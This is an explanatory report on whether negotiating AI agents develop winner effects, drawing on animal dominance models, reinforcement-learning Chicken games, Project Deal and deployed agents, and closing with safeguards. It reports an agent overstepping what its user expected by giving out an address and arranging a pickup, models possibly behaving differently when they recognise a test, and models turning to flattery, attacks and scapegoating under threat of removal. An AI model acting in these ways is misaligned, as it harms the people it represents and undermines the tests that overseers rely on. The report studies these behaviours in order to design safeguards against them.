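In bargaining experiments, too, an agent that reads about its recent victory just before a new negotiation might guess what the experimenter is looking for, because winner effects appear in research on animals, sport and finance. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a familiar game would help, because a model can recognise its structure under different labels. They suggest inventing a new game or looking inside the model for signs of recognition, though they consider the available methods unsettled.

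However, a model that can name an effect when asked may not act on it. The models in their test answered a question that invited them to look for a theory, while an agent buying printer paper gets no such prompt. Bargaining agents also often fail to use what they know. TASMAN's agents identified the saboteur and still voted in ways that let it succeed. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents could state what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this knowledge when making concessions.

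The published research also supports more than one response. An agent that had read it all could justify yielding after a loss, as the rivulus does, or demanding more, as people do when they feel their partner owes them something. Recognition alone wouldn't determine which it chose.

The objection also matters less for some purposes. If a company's agent makes tougher demands after reading about its last success, the company loses the same deals whether the agent has revised its estimate of its strength or is imitating human negotiators. Recognition becomes a serious problem if the agent behaves this way only because it has noticed a test, since the effect would then disappear in real use. To reduce that risk, an experimenter could place the earlier result among ordinary orders, invoices and messages, as in the year-long shop simulation, instead of directly before the new negotiation.

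A further check would ask separate copies of the model, which take no part in the bargaining, to read the same files and predict how the agent will behave in each group. The negotiating agents never see this question, so it can't influence them. If the copies predict a winner effect and the agents show one of the same size, the agents may have recognised a known result and played along with it. That explanation becomes much less plausible if the agents' behaviour changes in ways the copies fail to predict, such as a strong effect with new suppliers and none with familiar ones.

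## How early outcomes can turn into lasting rank

The experiment proposed in the last section would measure how one result changes the next negotiation. When the same agents keep meeting, these changes can accumulate, so that even a small winner effect leaves agents that started out equal with different ranks. This depends mainly on how often the agents meet and how quickly they forget past results.

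### Two equals and a score

Suppose two agents each start with a score of 0. A win adds 1 to an agent's score and a loss subtracts 1. If an agent leads its opponent by d, its chance of winning their next contest is

1 / (1 + e^−d)

Each agent has an even chance of winning the first contest. The result leaves the winner at 1 and the loser at −1, a lead of 2, which gives the winner a 0.88 probability of winning the second contest. A second win extends the lead to 4 and raises the probability to 0.98. The probability that the first winner never loses to the other agent is therefore 0.88 × 0.98 × 0.998 and so on, which comes to 0.86.

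The same win helps less against a stranger than in a rematch. An agent that has won once leads a newcomer with a score of 0 by 1 and wins 73% of the time. Past winners in the pooled animal studies won about two-thirds of their contests, which corresponds to steps of 0.69 instead of 1. Even with these smaller steps, the first winner would also win the rematch 80% of the time and, if it did, would win the next one 94% of the time.

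Forgetting works against this. If both scores halve between contests, the first winner's lead shrinks from 2 to 1, and its chance of winning again is 0.73. That chance rises to 0.82 after a second win but never exceeds 0.88, however long the streak, and a single defeat erases the lead. For example, an agent that has won twice in a row enters the third contest 1.5 ahead. If it loses, it falls 0.5 behind, which shrinks to 0.25 after the scores halve.

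### How much forgetting a rank can survive

Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1996) used feedback of this kind to explain how paper wasps form ranks. In *Dominance Orders in Animal Societies*, they trace the idea to work by Hogeweg and Hesper in the 1980s. In a common version of their model, agents wander over a grid and fight when they meet, so they fight more often when the grid is crowded. The main result, described in *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), is that the agents stay equal unless their density exceeds a critical value, above which a hierarchy forms.

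Lacasa and Luque, in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, derive the threshold mathematically. The reasoning is short for two agents that meet at every step. When the lead d is small, the leader's chance of winning is about 1/2 + d/4. A win adds 2 to the lead and a loss takes 2 away, so the average change is

2 × (1/2 + d/4) − 2 × (1/2 − d/4) = d

Each contest therefore doubles a small lead d on average. If the agents then keep a share k of their scores, the lead becomes 2kd, which grows only if k is above one-half. In a large group, agents have to keep more than two-thirds of their scores, because beating one rival leaves everyone else's score unchanged. Agents that lose their scores more slowly can compete less often and still build a lead. For example, if two agents lose only 10% of their scores per step, a contest in about one step out of nine is enough.

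Just above the threshold, ranks form but can still reverse. When two agents keep 60% of their scores, the equations settle at an average lead of about 2.6, which gives the leader a 93% chance of winning. Two defeats in a row would still put the leader behind.

A language-model agent's record doesn't fade in this way. A past round stays in the context window in full until it drops out. If two agents used the same scoring rule but counted only their latest contest, the last winner would win again 88% of the time, and the two would swap places about every eight contests. If they counted the last two contests, an agent that had won both would lose only one time in 56, and even then the next contest would be a coin toss, so rank would last much longer.

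Other versions of the model make losses count for more than wins. Stauffer reports in *Asymmetry in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al* that the critical density falls from 0.32 to 0.134 when a loss counts twice as much as a win, and to 0.006 when it counts four times as much. This version also gives past results more weight when the group is already unequal, a change introduced in *Phase transition in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al* after simulations had suggested that the original threshold was an artefact.

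Lacasa and Luque found that, with the change, a group that starts out perfectly equal stays equal at any density. Simulations showed a hierarchy because they began with a short phase that let inequality build up. Stauffer's figures therefore show when existing ranks survive, which can be much easier than creating them.

In *Bonabeau model on a fully connected graph*, Malarz, Stauffer and Kułakowski found something similar without a grid. In groups of 175 or more, the amount of forgetting needed to remove ranks depended on how unequal the agents were at the start. In smaller groups, this initial inequality made no difference.

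### What winning and losing each contribute

The biologist Lee Dugatkin built a model in 1997 to separate the two effects. Kura, Broom and Kandler (2015), in *Modelling dominance hierarchies under winner and loser effects*, reran it 10,000 times for each combination of settings. Four agents start with a strength of 10. A win multiplies an agent's strength by 1 + W and a loss multiplies it by 1 − L. An agent's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both. If W and L are both 0.1, the first winner has a strength of 11 and the loser 9, so the winner takes a rematch 55% of the time. (This is the earlier rule again, with the logarithm of strength as the score.)

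Dugatkin's agents can also refuse to fight. In the basic version, an agent knows only its own strength and assumes that every opponent still has a strength of 10. It fights if its own strength is at least 10 and otherwise retreats, which counts as a loss.

| Effects present | Typical result after 1,000 meetings | Meetings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Winner effect only (W = 0.1) | Four distinct ranks | 395 to separate all four |
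| Loser effect only (L = 0.1) | One agent on top, the other three hard to rank | 11 to separate the top agent |
| Both (W = 0.3, L = 0.2) | A clear top agent, and usually a clear second | 47 to separate the top agent |

With only a loser effect, one defeat takes an agent below 10 and it never fights again. The agent that never loses ends up with about 166 wins over each of the other three, which avoid one another. In 55% of runs, at least two of the four agents never beat anyone. Biologists call a group with one ruler and no clear order below it despotic. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy* (2021) gives hamsters and gorillas as examples.

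With only a winner effect, no agent falls below 10, so the agents keep fighting until they are fully ranked from top to bottom. This takes much longer, but a stronger effect speeds it up. At W = 0.3, the four ranks separate after 153 meetings instead of 395.

When both effects are present, luck in the first few contests can decide how many agents stay in the competition. With the settings in the last row, the second-ranked agent was clearly ahead of the third in 82% of runs. In the other 18%, it had lost enough early fights to fall below 10 and give up for good. Dugatkin ran each combination only once, so he could not see this variation.

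These shapes also depend on what the agents know. When Kura and colleagues let agents see each opponent's current strength, four distinct ranks formed under every combination of effects, because an agent that had lost could still recognise a weaker rival. A bargaining agent that first checked how its new counterpart had been doing would resemble these agents, while one that yielded to everyone after one bad deal would resemble those in the version without this information.

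### Do real groups form ranks this way?

Bekoff (2000) found that a modified version of Dugatkin's model agreed well with observations of coyotes, but other evidence is less favourable. *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016) describes an experiment on a species of cichlid fish that has a loser effect but no winner effect. Fish that had lost earlier lost again 87% of the time when they met one opponent in isolation, but in groups of four they lost 59% of their contests, which chance alone could explain. If early defeats led to further defeats, the loser effect should have been as strong or stronger in groups.

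Chase and Lindquist also point to an analysis in which three winner–loser models, including Bonabeau's and Dugatkin's, fitted groups of four hens poorly. In *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022) reply that the analysis left out the spatial part of the third model, DomWorld. In the full model, losers flee to the edge of the group and mostly meet others of similar rank, so fewer contests can upset the order. This model developed ranks much as hens do, and the resemblance was much weaker when the researchers removed either space or the winner–loser effect. They had increased the intensity of aggression until the simulated ranks were as orderly as the hens', so the match in orderliness is not evidence for the model, but the other patterns it reproduced are better support.

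A hierarchy is weak evidence of a winner effect because, as *Game theory in biology* explains, one can also form if animals judge each other's strength afresh in every contest. A hierarchy may also change over time. *Self-organization and time-stability of social hierarchies* (2017) describes structures in winner–loser models that last a long time before others replace them.

### Learning instead of a fixed bonus

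In Leimar and Bshary's model, the winner effect arises from learning, whereas Bonabeau and Dugatkin wrote it into their rules. Groups of eight animals that differ in fighting ability learn from rewards and penalties whether to attack or submit. Their learning speed and their tendency to generalise from one opponent to another evolve over thousands of generations.

Most pairs settled their relationship in their first contest. Rank mostly followed ability, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.89 in most cases. In the two-agent model, the top rank went to whoever won a coin toss. Here, ability would produce a ranking anyway, and early luck only makes it less exact.

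Each survivor then recovered from its injuries and met a new, inexperienced opponent of exactly equal ability. Top-ranked animals showed a winner effect and lower-ranked ones showed a considerably stronger loser effect, so both effects extend beyond opponents the animals had already fought.

The loser effect was strongest when the top animal took everything that depended on rank but most offspring didn't depend on rank. A weak animal then had little to gain from fighting and could still breed without fighting, so it stopped competing early. Leimar and Bshary call this the opt-out loser effect. Smith and Dukas describe similar choices in real animals. Some losers wait for the dominant individual to weaken or die, and low-ranking male chimpanzees lead a female away from the group to mate.

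For stable ranks to form, fighting must also risk harm. Without injury or the risk of death, the animals in this model kept fighting and formed no hierarchy. In bargaining, the equivalent harm from refusing to yield is a lost deal. If an agent's instructions attach no penalty to an impasse, this model gives no reason to expect stable ranks.

### Six agents playing Chicken

In 2024, *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested whether artificial agents would form a hierarchy without a rule requiring it. The agents were small neural networks, not language models, that learned by trial and error. In each population, six agents repeatedly met in random pairs and played Chicken. When a hawk (an agent that refused to swerve) met a dove (one that swerved), the hawk got 5 points and the dove got −2. Two doves got 0 each, and two hawks got −10 each. Each agent could see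 only its opponent's identity number.

All 300 populations settled into stable ranks, producing 248 different hierarchies. The most common hierarchies appeared only three times each. Seventeen of the 248 contained cycles, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

A quick calculation suggests that chance decided who came out on top. Six agents can form 720 different ladders. If 283 populations each picked one at random, about 234 different ladders should appear, and the actual number was 231. (This assumes that each of the 17 hierarchies with cycles appeared in one population.)

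However, something must have linked an agent's relationships with different opponents. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible sets of pairwise relationships. Only 720 of these, or 2.2%, are ladders. If a separate coin toss had decided each pair, the result would nearly always have contained cycles. The outcome of one relationship could have affected the next, or the untrained networks could have differed randomly in how aggressive they were.

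The researchers tested whether ranks depended on recognising opponents by replacing the identity number with a random one in a growing share of contests. As agents became less able to identify each other reliably, the difference in aggression within pairs shrank. Once ranks had formed, an agent's aggression therefore depended on which opponent it faced. A middle-ranked agent played hawk against those below it and dove against those above. Because the agents had no notes or transcripts, the ranks were stored only in their weights.

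Another experiment suggests a general effect during learning. The researchers placed a few trained agents among untrained newcomers, which took the identity numbers of the agents they replaced. With two trained agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched the original hierarchy, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The veterans yielded to some newcomers and pressed others, depending on the identity number each had inherited. They could not have directly shown the newcomers how to treat one another, so newcomers that had often got their way with the veterans must have become more aggressive towards other newcomers too. This is close to a general winner effect with assigned wins, since the newcomers had no skill or history to explain the difference.

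The size of the match fits this reading. In a ladder of six, two veterans chosen at random divide the four newcomers into groups ranked above both, between them and below both. On average, three of the six possible pairs of newcomers have members in different groups. If experience with the veterans settled the order within those three pairs and chance settled the rest, 75% of the relationships between newcomers would match the original on average.

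Higher learning rates, which kept changing the agents' weights quickly, made ranks less stable. In early tests with these rates, agents held a rank for some time and then moved to another.

### Ranks without a history of wins

In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), agents learned to avoid each other from symmetric starting positions and settled into unequal roles, with one side pressing and the other giving way. The 2024 study also found unequal behaviour after an equal start, but an unequal outcome alone doesn't show that an early win caused it.

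A player can also gain an advantage through commitment instead of experience. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) had learning agents and simulated humans play Chicken. One type of simulated human relied on brute force and did much better than the learning agents, which had to adapt to it. This isn't a winner effect, because the advantage came from a fixed way of playing and not from earlier wins. When two players of this type met, they crashed repeatedly.

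Language-model agents can fall into unequal roles because of how a prompt is laid out. Huynh and colleagues found that the agent listed first tended to defect and the second to cooperate. An experimenter testing whether early wins lead to lasting rank would therefore have to swap the order of the agents between runs. None of these three studies followed language-model agents from an early win to a lasting rank.

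### Fewer crashes, unequal shares

The payoffs in the 2024 study show who gains when ranks form. Without ranks, two identical players can reach a balance in which each plays hawk at random with the same probability, q. At that balance, hawk and dove must earn the same on average:

5(1 − q) − 10q = −2q

This gives q = 5/13, or about 38%. Both players are hawks in about 15% of contests. Each player's average payoff is −10/13, or about −0.77 points, per contest.

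If one player always presses and the other always yields, they never crash. The dominant player earns 5 and the subordinate −2, an average of 1.5. The pair does much better than under random play, but the subordinate does 1.23 points worse per contest.

The subordinate can't improve its position by fighting back alone. If the dominant player always plays hawk, the subordinate gets −10 by playing hawk too, instead of −2 by giving way. Playing hawk gives the subordinate a better payoff only if the dominant player gives way more than 8/13 (about 62%) of the time.

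In a ranking of six agents, most are subordinate to some opponents and dominant over others, so losses differ less between agents than they do in a single pair. The table shows each agent's average if it meets the other five equally often.

| Rank | Opponents it dominates | Average points per contest | Compared with random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | +5.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | +4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 | +3.0 |
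| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.0 | −1.2 |

Five of the six agents do better than they would under random play, though the fifth-ranked agent barely gains. The lowest-ranked agent does worse, and since all six started out equal, it ended up last largely by chance.

Two players could avoid crashes and still share the points equally by taking turns as the hawk, which would give each an average of 1.5 points. The agents in the 2024 study could not do this because they saw only their opponent's identity, which doesn't reveal whose turn it is. A language-model agent that can read what happened in the last round could take turns.

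## Escalation and entrenched advantage in deployed agents

The hierarchies in the last section formed in simulations where nobody lost money. Companies now sell agents that bargain for real people and keep some memory between tasks, so an agent's early results could affect its owner's later deals. Whether they do depends partly on what the agent's memory contains, and companies publish little about that.

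### What the new agents remember

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that fills in forms, makes purchases and negotiates. Meta's *Introducing Muse* gives the examples of selling a car for more and lowering a bill. Muse remembers "what matters" to its users. They can tell it to forget specific things and can see an audit trail of everything it has done. Meta doesn't mention a memory of past deals or say whether Muse consults its audit trail before negotiating again.

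*This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a Facebook Marketplace sale in which Meta's Muse negotiated a price, gave the buyer the seller's address and arranged a pickup. The seller, Matt Robb, didn't realise that anyone was coming. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* reports that Robb says a standing permission for Marketplace messages let Muse do this, though he had expected it to ask again before a visit.

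OpenAI's competing agents, called dots, became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide in December 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists tasks such as looking for a better internet deal and asking a shop for a refund, once the user approves, because a television has dropped in price. The Japanese launch page, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), says that dots learn continuously from feedback and pick up their user's preferences and way of thinking.

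OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, but doesn't keep every detail. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system that condenses such material into a summary of the user's preferences, projects and constraints. A negotiated discount could enter this kind of memory through a chat or an email. But these descriptions cover what users want rather than how their negotiations went, so they don't settle whether either company's agents keep a record of past wins.

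Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that each Muse user has a separate virtual machine, which other users' agents can't reach. One user's success therefore can't pass directly to another user's agent, but it could pass through training. Meta lets users opt out of having their interactions train its models, which implies that it may train on the interactions of those who don't. If training on successful negotiations made the model firmer, every user's agent would be affected, and deleting notes would not undo the change.

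### Three sources of lasting advantage

An agent may keep getting better deals than its counterparts because it runs on a stronger model, benefits from its reputation or responds to its own record of past deals. Only the last of these is a winner effect. A company could tell these causes apart by removing them one at a time.

| Source of the advantage | Where it is stored | What would remove it |
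|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | The model's weights | Giving both sides the same model |
| A reputation | Other parties' records | Hiding the agent's identity from new counterparts |
| The agent's own record | Its context window or memory store | Deleting or replacing the record |

These sources of advantage can also reinforce each other. A stronger model wins more often, so its notes contain more wins and its counterparts remember more of them. If the notes don't affect how it bargains, an agent that gains $2 more per deal than its rivals will be $20 ahead after ten deals. If each win also leads it to bargain harder and raises that margin by 5%, it will be about $25 ahead. A growing margin per deal is therefore a reason to look for feedback from the notes, though a growing reputation could have the same effect.

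Reputation is the hardest of the three for a company to control. Wang and Schmid found that human negotiators got worse deals when new counterparts knew about their previous poor deals. Clearing an agent's memory would not delete its counterparts' records. A reputation could also attach to a model instead of a customer. If suppliers learned that agents built on a certain model usually yield after the third refusal, they could hold out against every customer using that model, including a company whose agent had never negotiated before.

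### A week of trading between agents

The clearest evidence that a stronger model gets better deals for real people comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. In the run that determined which goods the employees exchanged, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

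Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, the researchers randomly assigned each person either Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could compare prices for the same item under different models.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Together, these estimates imply that an item cost about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, or about a quarter of the mean price of $20.05. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. However, the agents chose whom to trade with, so some of Opus's advantage may come from finding better opportunities rather than bargaining.

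People hardly noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the fair midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. People who overlook the effect of a weaker model may also overlook an agent that gradually becomes softer or tougher after its early deals.

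Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After Anthropic corrected for this, the remaining difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that chance could also easily explain.

A direct order to be aggressive had little measured effect on prices, but the data are too imprecise to conclude that a remembered win would have even less. The published p-value for buyers (0.778) implies a margin of error of almost $4 in either direction, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers more than switching to Opus did. People also chose their own instructions, whereas the models were assigned at random.

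Project Deal did not test whether a good deal affected an agent's next one, but its data might allow such a test. The same people took part in both all-Opus markets, with the same model and the same instructions, and in the real market agents made more than five deals each on average. If an agent happened to get a good first deal in one market and a poor one in the other, lasting skill could not explain a difference in how it bargained afterwards. The analysis would have to account for the money and goods the agent had left.

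### Stronger models and weaker counterparts

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran over 5,000 games with more than 30 models. Groups of up to ten agents divided items, bargained over treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. More capable agents increased the total gains but also took more from weaker counterparts. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. Differences in capability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably improve their results.

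Upgrading one side's agent can therefore create more total value but leave the other side worse off. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports a similar advantage in consumer sales, where larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's in that study, while the two mattered about equally in Project Deal.

Capability doesn't fully determine who gains. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the division of gains varied markedly between model providers, and a provider's typical style could outweigh a difference in capability. How a model bargained with copies of itself did not reliably predict how it would do against another provider's model. The cardboard agent's log might therefore show a month-long winning streak because its suppliers happened to use models that it bargains well against, and the streak would end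 when the suppliers changed.

None of these studies tests whether past wins carry over to later negotiations, so their evidence concerns the advantage of a stronger model rather than a winner effect.

### When both sides remember winning

An advantage can become entrenched only if the other side keeps yielding. If both sides expect to win, the more likely harm is a failed deal. The same negotiation can lead both sides to expect to win, for example if a cardboard buyer records that it got 12% off and the supplier records that it sold all its stock at a profit.

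Suppose each agent demands 60% of the surplus if its latest note records a win and 40% if it records a loss, and never moves from that demand. If half the agents' latest notes record wins and half record losses, and the agents meet at random, a quarter of the pairs will be two past winners. These pairs demand 120% of the surplus between them and cannot agree, but all the others can. If every agent's latest note records a win, no pair can agree.

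The agents' next demands depend on how they record the impasse. If both record it as a loss, both demand 40% next time and can agree. If their memory systems store only completed deals, both are just as firm in their next negotiation. A company that wants to prevent escalation should therefore make sure its agents record failed negotiations.

Real agents move from their opening demands. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, agents tended to accommodate the other side from turn to turn, and opening offers influenced them more than any longer-term plan did. Two agents that both remember winning might therefore open far apart and still compromise.

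*Advancing AI Negotiations* reports some evidence of the trade-off between firmness and agreement from a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often but claimed less in them than dominant agents did. These differences came from the instructions, and the competition did not test whether earlier results affected later negotiations.

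### Debate under threat of removal

Competition alone can make agents hostile. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 debate over several rounds. In some debates, the prompt told the models that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". Another language model rated their replies for flattery, inflammatory tone, exaggerated self-praise and attacks on opponents, and the researchers averaged these ratings into an over-competition score. In another version, a fair judge commented on the quality of the proposals after each round.

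| Task | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat of removal, fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Writing research proposals | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Writing persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat, not a memory of winning, raised the scores. The experiment therefore supports the claim that agents can escalate under competitive pressure, but it doesn't show a winner effect.

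In another version, which comes closer to a winner effect, the agents voted out the member with the worst proposal after each round. Those in the third round had survived two votes, so they had a record of success. In the essay debates, the rating for ambition to win in the agents' explanations of their votes rose from 0.05 in the first round to 0.80 in the third. The rating for scapegoating, or criticising a rival to save oneself, rose from 0.08 to 0.42.

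But the set of models had also changed, because the group usually removed Claude first and Grok second. Each survivor also had fewer rivals left to beat. A better test would compare models that survived a vote with the same models in an equally small group whose other members had left because of a technical fault.

After the debates, Ma and colleagues gave each model a questionnaire twice, telling it once that it had won and once that it had lost, regardless of the real result. Gemini criticised its rivals in 59.6% of its answers when told it had won and 3.5% when told it had lost, while the other three models changed little. The direction of the effect was unstable, however. In a ten-model version that also let models answer that their rivals had helped them, Gemini criticised rivals in 6.7% of its answers when told it had won and 21.3% when told it had lost. The questionnaire also did not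 measure how the models behaved in the next debate.

### Attacks before any history exists

In Chupilkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. The first attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was to attack a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, and the worst was to be the only one not to attack. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of each of four versions, for a total of 320 games.

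In the basic version, 52 of 80 games ended in an attack, and 51 of those attacks came in the first period. The agents had no history yet, so a remembered win can't have caused those 51 attacks. An attack also ended the game, so no agent could build on a successful one. The study shows that conflict can start without any history, so conflict between deployed agents would not by itself be evidence of a winner effect.

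Of the 29 games that passed the first period without an attack, only one ended in an attack later. This is weak evidence that peace sustains itself, because the first period had already separated the peaceful models from the aggressive ones. Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in this version, played 20 of the 29 games.

Adding a public message channel reduced the number of games that ended in an attack to 34 of 80. The agents often cited their peaceful history in these messages, such as "five periods of successful cooperation". The messages can't explain most of the reduction, because agents could read them only in later periods and attacks in the first period had already fallen from 51 to 33. The prospect of communicating, or the change in the prompt, is a more likely cause.

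### Reasons to expect less trouble

An agent's owner can erase its record of wins and losses at any time, which is not possible with an animal, so early wins may do little lasting harm. But owners have more reason to reset an agent that keeps losing than one that keeps winning, so voluntary resets would remove loser effects more often than winner effects. A reset agent could also relearn the same lesson from its old transcripts if they survive.

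Stable roles can reduce conflict. In the simulated games of Chicken, most agents gained more from avoiding crashes than they lost by yielding. Two companies might likewise avoid failed negotiations if both knew which of them usually gave way. The company or person whose agent usually gave way would still get worse deals, and Project Deal suggests that people may not notice this.

Becoming firmer after a win can also be the right response, for example when a buyer has learned how low a supplier will go. Ideally, a safeguard would remove only the part of a win's influence that such information doesn't justify, because erasing every trace of past deals would discard the information too.

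### Safeguards from the first note to the final offer

A company can intervene when its agent writes a record, by having it log offers without drawing lessons from them. In such a ledger, the cardboard agent would record that it asked twice for 12% off and that the supplier agreed on condition of collection by Friday, but not that holding firm works. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's method similarly rebuilds guidance from raw outcomes, and it improved agents' results in household and shopping tasks.

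*GENEGO* presents a negotiating agent that keeps such a ledger. The agent also estimates the other side's priorities and follows a tit-for-tat rule that keeps it above its walk-away threshold. On a multi-issue negotiation benchmark, it averaged 22.0 points, compared with 19.1 for a strong agent that relied on its prompt alone.

To estimate priorities, the agent repeatedly judges which of two issues matters more to its partner. It combines these judgments in a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each issue a positive score. The probability that the partner cares more about issue A than issue B is then

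a / (a + b)

where a and b are the scores of the two issues. If price scores 3 and delivery time scores 1, the probability that price matters more is 75%. The agent got the whole order of priorities right on 82% of turns. Its confidence was also informative, since it was right 14% of the time when confidence was low and 94% when it was high. An agent with estimates like these can decide where to hold firm from evidence about its present partner, without relying on its past success.

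The published result covers the whole package, so it doesn't show how much the ledger contributed. It also measures points won in a negotiation, not how one negotiation affects the next. A ledger still shows whether an agent got a good price, so it could reduce a winner effect without preventing it.

Separate memory for each counterpart acts on retrieval and would confine the influence of Monday's note to Monday's supplier. The agent would also lose useful knowledge about the wider cardboard market. Separate memory would not prevent disputes between partners with a shared history, which caused most of the impasses in the experiments with coin tosses and trivia quizzes. No study covered here has tested it as a safeguard against winner effects. (Muse's virtual machines separate one user from another, not one counterpart from another.)

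Expiry limits how long a result can influence an agent, but the number of results kept depends on how often the agent negotiates. If notes expire after 30 days, an agent that negotiates daily has about 30 results on record, while one that negotiates quarterly usually has none. The busiest agents, whose results have the most chances to accumulate, would therefore keep the longest records. Limiting the number of results instead would avoid this. Shorter histories often increased cooperation in the repeated games between language models, but nobody appears to have tested whether expiry weakens a winner effect.

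A fixed walk-away limit acts on the offer itself. If a program outside the model blocks any payment above $100 a pallet, no series of losses can make the cardboard agent pay more. But after several wins, the agent might still refuse a price of $92 that the company would gladly pay. To prevent that, the company would need a second rule, such as accepting any price up to $92 once the supplier has refused to go lower. *GENEGO* includes a walk-away threshold, but only as part of the package, and the second rule remains untested here.

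Human approval offers limited protection. Meta says Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as purchases, but Robb's experience suggests that a standing permission can remove a check the user expects. Even a careful user who sees the deal on offer can't see what deal the agent would have reached with a different history.

One safeguard, a fair judge, has direct experimental support against hostile debate but not against winner effects. On the factual questions, however, accuracy under threat of removal was 10% with the judge and 20% without it. In a negotiation, a judge would also need to know both sides' private limits to tell whether a refusal was reasonable.

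An audit can directly measure how an agent's record of wins and losses affects its negotiating. The company would give one copy of the agent its real notes, another the same notes with the wins changed to losses, and a third a neutral history of equal length, then have each copy negotiate with the same scripted supplier. Liu and colleagues made this kind of swap when they replaced the visible history in repeated games, and it changed how much the agents cooperated. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends simulating the specific pairing of two vendors' models before letting them bargain. A company could add the record swap to that simulation, but no published audit appears to have done this for a deployed negotiating agent.

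The audit could test for firmness that past results can't justify by borrowing from the bargaining experiment proposed earlier. Copies of the agent would negotiate with a new supplier over a different product, and some would also get a note saying that a coin toss decided the past deals.
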